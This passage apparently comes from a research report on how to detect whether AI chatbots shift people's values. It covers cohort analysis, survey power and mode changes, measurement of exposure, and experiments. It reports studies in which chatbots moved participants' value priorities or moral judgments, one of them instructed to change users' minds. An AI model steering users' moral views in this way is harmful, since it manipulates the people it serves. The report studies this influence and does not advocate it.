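
A researcher could find the difference sooner by comparing 20-year-olds in 2022 with 20-year-olds in 2032. But these groups differ in both birth year and survey year, so the gap combines cohort and period effects. To attribute the gap to growing up with AI, she would have to show that older age groups had not departed from their earlier trends.

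The two kinds of effect are likely to occur together because young people use chatbots more. Suppose that between 2022 and 2026 AI moved people under 30 by 0.10 SD and people over 60 by 0.02 SD, only because the young used it more. This would be a period effect of unequal size, but in two surveys it would look much like the arrival of a new generation. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that the standard model is wrong to assume that age, period and cohort have separate effects that add up, and treats a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period. That description suits AI well, but estimation is still difficult because, as Fosse and Winship note, each interaction added to the standard model makes the identification problem worse.

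Later surveys could help, because people who are 18 to 29 in 2026 will be 28 to 39 in 2036. If they still differ from earlier cohorts at the same age, even those who no longer use chatbots much, AI will have had a lasting effect on their generation. If their shift has faded and the new twenty-year-olds show it instead, it is tied to a stage of life in which people use AI heavily. The evidence that most adults return to settled dispositions suggests that the shift will fade, but this evidence is weaker for people in their early twenties, whose values are still changing.

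Researchers can avoid the identification problem by comparing people in the same cohort who use AI to different degrees. Two people born in 2000 who answer the same survey in 2026 have the same age, period and cohort, so all three terms cancel when a researcher subtracts one person's predicted score from the other's, whatever the value of k. If daily users born in 2000 had moved 0.08 SD further since 2022 than non-users born in the same year, neither ageing nor generational replacement could explain the gap.

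Separating the effect of AI from ageing and generational replacement requires data on each person's AI use. Fosse and Winship discuss replacing the period variable with a measured cause, such as the unemployment rate, but warn that the original problem returns if that measure rises in a straight line. A national figure for AI use that rose by the same amount every year would have this problem, because it would give the same information as the calendar year.

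Researchers can in principle estimate age, period and cohort effects together if they measure every route by which one of them influences the outcome. *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) makes this a condition of the method. For the period effect, researchers would have to measure inflation, wars and elections as well as AI, which is hardly feasible. Measuring only some of the routes is still useful as a check. If a break in the trend after 2022 is just as large among people with almost no exposure to AI, something else probably caused it.

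Comparing AI users with non-users in the same cohort also has weaknesses. Users may already have been changing in a different direction from non-users before they started using AI. Any influence that also reaches non-users indirectly would move the whole cohort together, so the gap between users and non-users would not show it. In the national averages, it would again look like an ordinary period or cohort effect.

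## How small a change can existing values surveys detect?

Projecting an old trend to 2026, or comparing chatbot users with non-users born in the same year, requires surveys precise enough to show small differences. Most values surveys question one or two thousand people per country. Two surveys of that size can reliably detect a shift in a national average only if it is at least about an eighth of a standard deviation (SD). Opinion on slow-moving questions usually changes less than that in ten years. Several surveys also changed how they collect answers just as people were taking up AI, which can look like a change in values.

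### The surveys and where they stand

The World Values Survey has the widest coverage. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 in Canada and Thailand and aims to include over 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). Proposals for new questions closed on 1 December 2022 (World Values Survey Association, *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*), one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The published themes include science and technology but not AI, though national teams may add up to 40 questions of their own.

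The European Values Study has run every nine years since 1981. Its *Survey 2026* reports that the first country began interviewing in December 2025 and that others would follow during 2026. None of the thirteen subject areas it lists mentions AI. The previous wave was in 2017, so chatbots arrived between the two waves, but a pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine also began in that period.

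The European Social Survey runs more often. In *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026) expected 31 countries to take part in Round 12, which began in September 2025, and planned to release the data in November 2026 and April 2027. The questionnaire (European Social Survey, 2026) asks how often and for how long people use the internet, but its outline of topics does not mention AI.

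The American General Social Survey now usually runs every two years, most recently in 2024 and 2026. Household panels return to the same people, usually every year. The large ones in Germany (SOEP), Britain (Understanding Society) and Australia (HILDA) mainly cover income, work and health, and ask about values only occasionally. The Dutch LISS panel has a regular questionnaire on politics and values, most recently run between December 2025 and March 2026 (Elshout, 2026, *Politics and Values Wave 18*).

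| Survey | Who answers | Usual size | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | new sample each time | 1,200 or more per country | five years or more |
| European Values Study | new sample each time | 1,200 or more per country | nine years |
| European Social Survey | new sample each time | about 1,500 to 2,500 in most countries | two years |
| General Social Survey | new sample each time | about 3,300 in 2024 | two years |
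| LISS | same people | about 5,000 households | one year |
| SOEP, Understanding Society, HILDA | same people | tens of thousands of people in the largest | one year |

Other surveys do ask about AI. The International Social Survey Programme chose digital societies as its theme for 2024, and *How People Deal with the Advancement of Digitalization* (Kobayashi and Murata, 2025) reports Japanese respondents' hopes and anxieties about AI. ARK's *Module* shows that a Northern Irish survey asked people in 2025 how they use AI. For *DigiVox*, Wagner, Donnay and Stier asked members of an existing German panel about their awareness and use of AI and their attitudes to it. To connect AI use with values, though, a researcher needs to measure both in the same people, and preferably to have measured their values before they used AI.

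### The smallest detectable change

Suppose two surveys each question n people, and the answers have an SD of 1. The standard error of each average, which is its typical distance from the true figure due to chance in who was sampled, is √(d/n). Here d is the design effect, which measures how much precision a survey loses compared with a simple random sample. Surveys often lose precision because interviewers work in a limited number of neighbourhoods, where people resemble each other, and because analysts give some respondents more weight than others. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,500 interviews give the same precision as 1,000 from a simple random sample.

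The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2d/n). Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. A true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because half of all estimates would fall below it. To pass 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

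MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2d/n) = 2.8 × √(2d/n)

With n = 1,500 and d = 1.5, it is 2.8 × √0.002, or 0.125 SD.

If half the population uses AI and it moves them by 0.1 SD, the national average moves by only 0.05 SD. To detect that, each survey would need

n = 2d × (2.8/0.05)² = 3 × 3,136 ≈ 9,400 people.

If only a fifth of the population used AI, the average would move by 0.02 SD and each survey would need about 59,000 people. Halving the change quadruples the required sample.

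A panel is more precise because much of the difference between people stays the same from one survey to the next and cancels out when each person's earlier score is subtracted from the later one. If scores in the two surveys correlate at r, the formula becomes

MDE = 2.8 × √(2d(1 − r)/n)

If people's scores correlate at r = 0.7 between surveys, a panel of 1,500 can detect a change of 0.07 SD, and a panel of 2,800 can detect 0.05 SD. But 0.7 may be optimistic for a single value. In the Dutch data of Leijen and colleagues, scores correlated at about 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which would raise the smallest change that a panel of 1,500 can detect to 0.09 SD.

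These figures are for detecting any change. Detecting a change in a trend's slope is harder if there are few earlier surveys. With three equally spaced surveys of 1,500 people, a researcher draws a line through the first two and compares the third with it, but sampling error in the first two makes the projection uncertain. With eleven earlier surveys, the line is far more reliable, as long as the underlying trend was straight.

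| Comparison (design effect 1.5) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Two new samples of 1,500 | 0.125 SD |
| Two new samples of 3,300 | 0.08 SD |
| The same 1,500 people twice, r = 0.7 | 0.07 SD |
| The same 1,500 people twice, r = 0.53 | 0.09 SD |
| Third sample of 1,500 against a line through two earlier ones | 0.22 SD |
| Twelfth sample of 1,500 against a line through eleven earlier ones | 0.11 SD |

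Unreliable questions make changes even harder to detect. When random error accounts for a quarter of the variation in a score, a shift of 0.1 SD in the underlying value appears as a shift of 0.1 × √0.75, or 0.087 SD. The two tradition items in the European Social Survey's trial had a reliability of 0.40, so the same shift would appear as 0.063 SD, and the survey would need two and a half times as many people to detect it as with a perfectly reliable measure.

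Pooling countries greatly reduces sampling error. Surveys of 1,500 people in each of thirty countries could detect a change of 0.023 SD in the countries' joint average. But if national events make the change vary between countries with an SD of 0.1, the smallest detectable shift common to all of them rises to about 0.06 SD. Testing ten values separately in each of the thirty countries means 300 comparisons, of which about 15 would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if nothing had changed. A researcher should therefore choose the values and the expected direction of change before seeing the data.

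### Changes in how surveys collect answers

A larger sample cannot correct an error that affects everybody in it. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they want a lot of money than to say so on a form they fill in privately. If a survey replaces interviewers with a web form, measured self-enhancement could rise even if people's values haven't changed.

The European Social Survey is making this switch now. Its first nine rounds used only face-to-face interviews, and nine countries changed to self-completion (web or paper questionnaires) during the pandemic. In Round 12, 28 of the 31 expected countries use both methods, and from Round 13 in 2027–28 all will use self-completion only. *Transitioning the European Social Survey to a self completion data collection approach* attributes the switch to rising costs, falling response rates and a shortage of experienced interviewers.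 Other surveys are changing too. The Swiss part of the European Values Study, for example, used both interviews and a web questionnaire in 2017 but only the web in 2026, according to FORS's *EVS in a nutshell*.

The European Social Survey's *Data Collection* explains that a random half of each country's sample would get face-to-face interviews in Round 12, so that researchers can compare them with the new method. With 750 people in each half, the smallest difference between methods that a single country could detect is 0.18 SD, which is larger than many plausible effects of AI. Pooling 28 countries would reduce this to about 0.03 SD if the switch had the same effect everywhere. An analyst could instead avoid correcting for the switch by comparing only the face-to-face half with the previous round, but with 750 people in that half and 1,500 in the previous round, the smallest change a single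 country could detect is 0.15 SD.

For values, the new wording is a bigger obstacle. In Round 12, the European Social Survey cut its values questionnaire from 21 items to 20, reworded all of them and replaced the separate versions for men and women with a gender-neutral one. Both halves of the sample answer the new version, so researchers cannot measure the effect of the rewording by comparing them. Unless the organisers also put the old and new versions to comparable groups, nobody will be able to tell whether a break in Europeans' scores between 2023–24 and 2025–26 came from the new wording or from a change in their values.

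### Changes in who answers

Self-completion has not reduced response rates so far. In Britain, the response rate was 39% for self-completion and 28% for interviews, with data collection still under way (ESRC, *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026*, 2026). The average was 43% across countries that had finished self-completion (Ņikišins, *European Social Scientists Convene in Athens to Establish New Standards*, 2026). In Germany, self-completion had a much higher response rate than the interview rounds before and after it, with only small differences in sample bias and in how people responded (Schanze, Hahn and colleagues, *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany*, 2026).

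A higher response rate can still produce a less representative sample. Hanson and colleagues report that in many countries self-completion over-represents highly educated people more than interviews do. For Round 13, they advise national teams to consider extra efforts when a group's share of the sample differs from its share of the population by more than a quarter. A group that makes up 40% of the population could therefore fall to 30% of the sample before this advice applies. If its members score 0.3 SD below everyone else on openness, the sample's average would be 0.03 SD too high.

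Analysts can correct for a shortage of less educated respondents by giving more weight to those who answered. But this assumes that they resemble the less educated people who did not answer. If people who are curious about technology are more likely both to fill in a web questionnaire and to use chatbots, weighting by education will not remove the bias.

Panels have a similar problem, because the people who drop out may differ from those who stay. Repeated questioning can also change people's answers, an effect called panel conditioning. Someone who has rated the same portraits five times may have thought about them more than other people have, or learned to rush through them. Researchers can check for this by adding new members at intervals and comparing their answers with those of long-standing members of the same age and background.

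### Questions that change meaning

Even with the same method and the same kind of sample, an answer may come to mean something different. The usual test for this, called a test of measurement invariance, starts from a simple model of how a person answers an item:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer, η (eta) is the strength of the underlying value, λ (lambda) is how strongly the item reflects that value, τ (tau) is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε (epsilon) is random error. The averages of two surveys are comparable only if λ and τ are the same in both. If τ rises, the average answer rises even if nobody's values have changed.

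One survey item describes a person who likes to think up new ideas and be original. Now that chatbots can supply ideas on request, some people may understand originality differently or find it less impressive. If answers to this item fell by 0.3 points and the other five openness items stayed the same, the six-item average would fall by 0.05 points, or about 0.06 SD if the average has an SD of 0.8. A test of invariance could detect this because only one item would have moved. It would not detect a change that moved every item on the scale equally, because that would look exactly like a change in the value itself.

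Translation may also cause differences. *Translation Methodology for the Spanish Version of the 2026 General Social Survey* (Schoua-Glusberg and Bautista, 2026) describes how translators incorporated drafts by language models into a process of review and pretesting. The European Social Survey will introduce similar drafts in Round 13. The review should catch most errors, but keeping the existing translations of repeated questions is safest for tracking change over time.

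### Answers written by language models

Respondents may also let an AI system answer for them. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked paid online workers to summarise a text and estimated that about 30% used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed participants from an online research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

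The share of respondents who use a chatbot is presumably lower for a values questionnaire than for writing tasks, because ticking "very much like me" is quicker than asking a chatbot. But software can now fill in a whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that took on an invented person's background and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless respondents and bots. This result doesn't show how many real surveys contain such answers.

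Surveys that anyone can join for payment are the most vulnerable to false questionnaires. The European Social Survey selects people at random and gives them access codes, so nobody can easily submit a thousand fakes. An invited person could still have an AI agent fill in the questionnaire, and Ņikišins reports that 60% to 90% of self-completed questionnaires are submitted online.

If language models answered 5% of questionnaires, and their value profile differed from the national average by 1 SD, the measured average would shift by 0.05 SD, the same as if AI had moved half the population by 0.1 SD. The shift would be towards the models' values, as it would if AI were influencing people. Heavy users of AI are probably the most likely to let it answer for them, so the shift would appear largest among them. A researcher could mistake these two patterns for strong evidence of AI's influence even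 if nobody's values had changed.

Survey organisations can block pasting, record how long each answer takes and ask respondents whether they used AI. None of this would reliably stop a program that imitates human timing. Verifying respondents' identity keeps out invented people but not real people who have AI answer for them. Face-to-face interviews provide a better check. If a shift appears online but not in interviews with a comparable sample, AI-written answers are one possible reason. The European Social Survey can make this comparison in Round 12 but not in Round 13.

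### Questions to add, and when

A single question on how often people use AI chatbots would fit beside the European Social Survey's existing questions on internet use. Three more would help considerably: when the person started using chatbots, whether they use them for personal advice or mainly for work, and which system they use most. Asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage is a different kind of exposure from using one to write spreadsheet formulas. People's reports of their own AI use contain errors, so the answers would need checking against other measures. An expert group at the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, agreed that household surveys should avoid technical definitions of AI in their questions.

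Adding these questions to a survey of new people would show how users and non-users differ now, but not how they differed before. The 2018 sample included people who later became heavy users, but nobody can identify them now. A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it has the earlier answers of both users and non-users. With 1,500 panel members, half of them users, and a correlation of 0.7 between their answers across surveys, comparing the two groups' changes could detect an effect on users of about 0.14 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take about 2,800 people, which the larger panels could provide.

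The Dutch part of the World Values Survey is well suited to such a comparison. Polcomm's *World Value Survey* describes a panel element that allows comparisons of the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026. The first two measurements predate ChatGPT, so they would show whether people who later used AI were already changing differently from everyone else. If the 2026 questionnaire did not ask about AI use, the organisers could still ask the same people in a short follow-up.

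Waiting for the next major redesign would take several years. The European Social Survey's two special modules for Round 13 are on welfare and social disconnectedness, according to Ņikišins. The deadline for first-stage proposals for Round 14 passed in April 2026, and the European Social Survey's *ESS Round 14* schedules data collection to start in September 2029. By then, people who have never used a chatbot may be too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group. Existing panels could ask about AI use in their next questionnaires, while many of their members still use it rarely or not at all.

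## How can a person's exposure to AI be measured?

A researcher with panel data on AI use can compare how values have changed among heavy users, light users and non-users. But people report their own use inaccurately, so some will be put in the wrong group. Even an accurate count of hours is a poor measure of how much advice someone took. Non-users are also exposed to AI indirectly. Most of these problems make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

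### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though part of the rise may come from a change in the question. It also found that 24% use a chatbot daily and 4% almost constantly. Use falls steeply with age. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. The full report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use any chatbot.

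Most of this use is practical. Among adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of those who are employed use them at work. One in five adults uses them for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship.

Adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 92.7% of respondents had used a language model, nearly twice the American share, but the British figure includes anyone who had tried one even once. Of those who had, 25.7% used one daily, which is 24% of all respondents and matches the American figure. Adoption figures also depend on who is sampled. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* warns that people who join online panels may be keener than others to try new technology.

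AI use still takes up a small share of people's time online. *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that share at 2.9% for language-model tools, slightly more than for news sites. Its data come from browser extensions that 4,608 volunteers installed on personal computers, and cover June 2024 to December 2025. PPC Land's *Gmail alone beats 300,000 sites as Alphabet takes 35% of desktop time* reports that the share was 5.1% among people aged 18 to 29 and 1.1% among those over 65. The gap is narrower in minutes, at about five and a half a day for the younger group and two for the older, because older people spend longer at their computers.

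AI companies can count conversations directly. The news site Tech Digest reports that OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Information-seeking, practical guidance and writing made up 77% of use. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, another press report on the study, says that messages unrelated to work rose from about 53% to 72% of the total in a year.

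A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek emotional support, advice or companionship. Pew's one adult in ten would be about a fifth of all chatbot users. Both figures could be right, because if a fifth of users sought emotional support in 15% of their chats, and everyone chatted equally often, such chats would make up 3% of the total. To study changes in values, a researcher needs to know how many people have these conversations and how often each person has them.

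### Four sources of data

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | use on any device, and people's reasons for it | use that people forget, hide or do not recognise as AI | the survey's organisers |
| Browser or device logs | sites visited and time spent | work computers, private browsing, often phone apps and what the chats said | the research team or panel company, with the user's consent |
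| Donated chat histories | the text and date of each message | light users, deleted chats, other services | the user |
| Provider records | conversations on one service | users' values, other services, sometimes business accounts | the company |

Browser logs miss a growing part of chatbot use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. This is probably because people moved to the phone app, where users spent 17 minutes a day. In a log of desktop browsing, a person who switched to the app would appear to have stopped using AI.

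Logs may also miss the most personal conversations. Adult sites barely appear in Lazer and colleagues' data, and Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026) explains that participants could switch to private browsing. Some may also switch before asking a chatbot whether to leave a husband. In a separate study of browsing, Pew Research Center (2025) could not see pages that require a login, which would exclude most saved chats.

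Donated histories contain the conversations themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, donated by 300 people who obtained their ChatGPT records using their right of access under European data-protection law. For research on values, the greatest advantage of these records is that they reach back almost to ChatGPT's release. Researchers who measured a panel's values in 2020 but never asked about AI could request the members' histories now and reconstruct each person's exposure year by year.

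The donors are far from typical, however. Karnam and colleagues recruited them from a site for paid research participants and required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Only four of the 300 were 65 or older. In WildChat, a larger collection from a free chatbot, nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users had only one conversation, which is too little to follow their exposure over time. WildChat's users also know that their conversations will be shared, so they may hold back.

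Provider records are the largest source, but each provider's cover only its own service, and trends on one service may not hold on another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the number of messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and fell slightly in WildChat. Companies also decide which outsiders see the records. Metaxa and Engler argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), based on two decades of social media research, that academics cannot rely on companies for access. A company could in principle send its users a values questionnaire and link the answers to their chats, but it would then be investigating its own influence.

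### How well self-reports match logs

Most surveys will have to rely on people's reports of their own AI use. A meta-analysis by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 comparisons of reported and logged digital media use from 44 studies, mostly of phones, and found a correlation of 0.38 between the two measures. The average report fell within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. Overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

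Few studies have checked people's reports of their chatbot use against records. A hostile commentary, beSpacific's *AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats*, quotes a study that compared reported AI use with 90 days of desktop Chrome history and found a correlation of 0.33, close to Parry and colleagues' figure. This may understate how accurate the reports were, because the browser history left out phones. A respondent who correctly reported using the app every day would have counted as inaccurate.

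*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, suggests that people may judge how much they use ChatGPT better than how they use it. It compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Minutes per session and activity on a typical day were similar in the two groups. But paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the histories, and the histories covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey answers. The thesis did not link answers to histories, so it cannot show whether any individual reported accurately, and groups of 24 can reveal only large differences.

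### What random error does to an estimate

Suppose a survey records a person's AI use as

x* = x + u

Here x is the true amount and u is a random error, unrelated to the person's use or values. If each extra hour a week truly moves a value by β, a regression on reported use will on average give

β* = β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)) = β × r²

where r is the correlation between reported and true use. The error spreads people out along the scale of reported use without spreading out their values, so the line through the data becomes flatter.

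If logs measured true use perfectly, the correlation between reported and true use (r) would be 0.38, and r² would be about 0.14. A true effect of 0.02 SD per weekly hour would then be estimated as 0.003 SD. But logs also contain errors. If they correlated at 0.8 with true use, and their errors were unrelated to those in the reports, r would be 0.38/0.8, or 0.475. The estimate would then be 0.0045 SD, still less than a quarter of the true effect.

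Random error also makes an effect harder to detect. A correlation of 0.10 between true use and a change in values would shrink to 0.038 with reported use. A researcher would then need a simple random sample of about 5,400 people, instead of 780, to detect it 80% of the time. If some panel members share their logs, the researcher can estimate r² from them and divide the whole panel's result by that estimate. This corrects the size of the estimated effect but widens its margin of error by at least the same factor, so the larger sample is still needed.

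Reporting errors that vary with the respondent can bias the estimate in either direction. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy varied with how much people used a medium, and one in which it varied with their well-being. People who value novelty might overstate their use of AI, and people who value tradition might understate it. Reported use would then correlate with openness to change even if AI had no effect on anyone's values.

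### Why hours are a weak measure of dose

Total hours of use don't show how much of what a person reads from an AI bears on how to live. A programmer who spends an hour fixing code with a chatbot reads little of this kind, while a woman who spends an hour asking whether to give up her job to look after her father reads a lot. If the advice influences her values and the code doesn't influence his, counting them as equally exposed dilutes the estimated effect, as random error does.

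The time users take to respond also doesn't show how much they read. In the conversations collected for *ShareChat* (2025), it had almost no correlation with the length of the AI's reply (0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.02 for Grok). A long pause may mean that someone is reading closely or doing something else.

Counting the words a person receives from AI may be no better. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the number of words participants received from the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities shifted. However, the experiment could reliably detect only slopes of about 0.1 scale points per 100 words or more. The median first reply ranged from 87 words for Gemini to 191 for Claude, and the median conversation had five turns. If later replies were as long as the first, participants received roughly 400 to 1,000 words. The largest shift, 0.43 points, would then be 0.04 to 0.1 points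 per 100 words, so the experiment could easily have missed a proportional relationship.

### Counting advice instead of hours

A better measure would start from what people ask about. Karnam and colleagues had a language model label each donated conversation by topic, and health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) were the most common. The same method could pick out conversations about family, religion, politics or work in which goals conflict. The measure would also separate requests for advice from requests for facts, because a reply to "Should I put my father in a home?" may suggest how to rank those goals, while a reply to "What does a nursing home cost?" leaves the ranking to the user.

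Reliance is how far a person acts on the AI's answer. Karnam and colleagues approximated this by recording whether users took up ChatGPT's suggestions about how to continue the conversation. Users did so in 18.3% of exchanges and declined in 24.6%, and the remaining replies contained no suggestion. The share of conversations with at least one accepted suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period. This measures reliance only roughly, because accepting an offer to put an answer into a table would presumably count as much as accepting advice to quit a job.

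These distinctions can reverse a ranking by hours, as in this invented example.

| Per month | Programmer | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a chatbot | 40 | 3 |
| Conversations | 200 | 20 |
| Share that seek personal advice | 1% | 40% |
| Conversations with personal advice | 2 | 8 |
| Times the person follows it | 1 | 4 |

The programmer spends thirteen times as long with the chatbot and receives a quarter as much personal advice.

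Exposure is better measured by the advice a person receives than by the advice they follow. A woman who already puts her career first is more likely to follow advice to keep her job, so the advice people follow would match their values even if it had never changed them. Recording reliance separately would show whether people who usually follow advice change more. The researcher would also need to know which choices the advice favored, which requires records of the models' outputs from that time.

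Surveys can approximate a person's exposure to AI by asking how often in the past month they asked a chatbot what to do about a personal matter, and how often they then followed the advice. People may remember these conversations better than the total hours they spent using chatbots, though nobody appears to have tested this. They may also be more reluctant to disclose the conversations than the hours.

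### Exposure without use

People also see AI output without opening a chatbot. In Pew's 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure. eMarketer's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online, but few understand it* summarises Pew's browsing records for 900 Americans in March 2025, when 58% saw such a summary and 13% visited an AI tool. At least 45% therefore saw an AI summary that month without visiting an AI tool in their browser.

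The search results below an AI summary may also be machine-written. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) ran 2,000 how-to searches on Bing and classed 10% of the sites it could analyse as mostly written by language models, compared with 4% of sites drawn at random from the web. People who have never used a chatbot may also be exposed to AI through other people, such as a sister who consulted a chatbot before giving advice or a priest who drafted a sermon with AI.

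Indirect exposure is the hardest kind to record. Metaxa and Engler point out that a search summary disappears when the user closes the page, so there is no history to donate. Browser extensions could save summaries as they appear. A survey could measure contact through other people by asking how many of the respondent's closest friends and relatives use chatbots for advice.

A comparison of users with non-users therefore measures the effect of more exposure relative to less. Suppose that AI has moved users by 0.10 SD and non-users by 0.03 SD in the same direction. If half the population uses AI, the national average has moved by 0.065 SD. A researcher who assumed that non-users were unexposed would take half of the 0.07 SD gap between the groups and estimate a shift of 0.035 SD, missing almost half of the change. If non-users had moved as far as users, she would find no effect.

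Misreporting shrinks the gap further. If one in ten self-described users had never used a chatbot, and one in five self-described non-users had, the 0.07 SD gap would fall to 0.049 SD.

Indirect exposure can also make the gap too large if non-users react against AI. Pew found that 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society. If distaste for chatbots moved non-users by 0.03 SD in the opposite direction from users, the gap would be 0.13 SD, which is more than AI's effect on the users. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by checking whether non-users with many AI-using friends have moved towards the users or away from them. She would need the non-users' earlier answers, because people tend to have friends who already share their values.

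## What do experiments show about AI's effect on the values of individuals?

Experiments avoid many of the problems of measuring exposure, because researchers randomly choose who is exposed to AI and can record everything it writes to them. Several have found that a few minutes with a chatbot or an AI-written text can shift people's opinions, moral judgments or value priorities, sometimes when nobody told the AI to persuade. But most measured the shift within the same session, and how much AI could change a population's values depends heavily on how long such shifts last.

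### Value priorities before and after a conversation

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to testing values directly. Its 200 participants each gave advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Another, an 18-year-old, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. The third had signed a lease two hours away from a younger sibling whose care fell mostly to him. After writing at least 30 words of advice on each dilemma, participants rated 19 portraits from the values questionnaire. They encountered AI only with the second dilemma.

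Then 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers had instructed all three models to help the person think, but not to recommend an action or advocate any value. All 150 opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, then typed freely. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words.

The shift of 0.51 SD towards personal values mentioned earlier was for ChatGPT users. Compared with the readers, Claude users shifted by 0.46 SD and Gemini users by 0.37 SD, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the models' effects really differed. The shift came mainly from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement (power and achievement). Their uncorrected ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

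After the third dilemma, the differences between the chatbot users and the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 scale points, and none was significant. But the chatbot users had not returned all the way to their starting scores. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, less than they had risen, while the readers' scores rose by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. Judging by the smallest difference between models that the experiment could detect, the margin of error for each model was about 0.26 points, or 0.3 SD. The experiment could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.1 SD.

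Participants answered the last questionnaire after a new dilemma as well as a delay, so the shift may have been tied to the dilemma being discussed. A woman who asks a chatbot about her own father will keep thinking about him for weeks, and her priorities may stay shifted for that long. Rahman and colleagues did not vary or measure participants' personal stakes in the dilemmas.

### What the comparison with readers measures

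The fixed text restated facts and considerations already in the dilemma, whereas the chatbots could raise new ones. Participants who talked to the chatbots also had to put their own thoughts into words, and the conversations took longer, with a median gap of 3.7 minutes. Any of these differences could have caused the shift. Talking to a friend or writing alone for ten minutes might have changed people's priorities just as much.

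The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to reading an AI text, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. To find out what caused the shift, the experiment would need at least two more groups, one that spent the same time writing down their own thoughts and one that talked to a person.

All three models moved people in the same direction, but the three results are not independent, because Rahman and colleagues compared all three models with the same 50 readers. If those readers happened to move less towards personal values than a typical group would, all three estimated effects would be too large.

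Some evidence suggests that the content of the conversations mattered. Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's replies than with replies that someone else had received from the same model about the same dilemma. But neither this overlap nor participants' opinion of the chatbot explained who shifted most. Participants also did not detectably converge on one ranking of values.

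### Did moral judgments stay changed for two weeks?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and used a chatbot that was told to change their minds. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked with the chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to change the participant's ratings of them, but chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

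The first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. If it was above 5, the chatbot brought up excuses such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. If it was below 5, the chatbot emphasised harm and duty. (At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.)

| Acts discussed | Participants | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 5, chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
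| Rated below 5, chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

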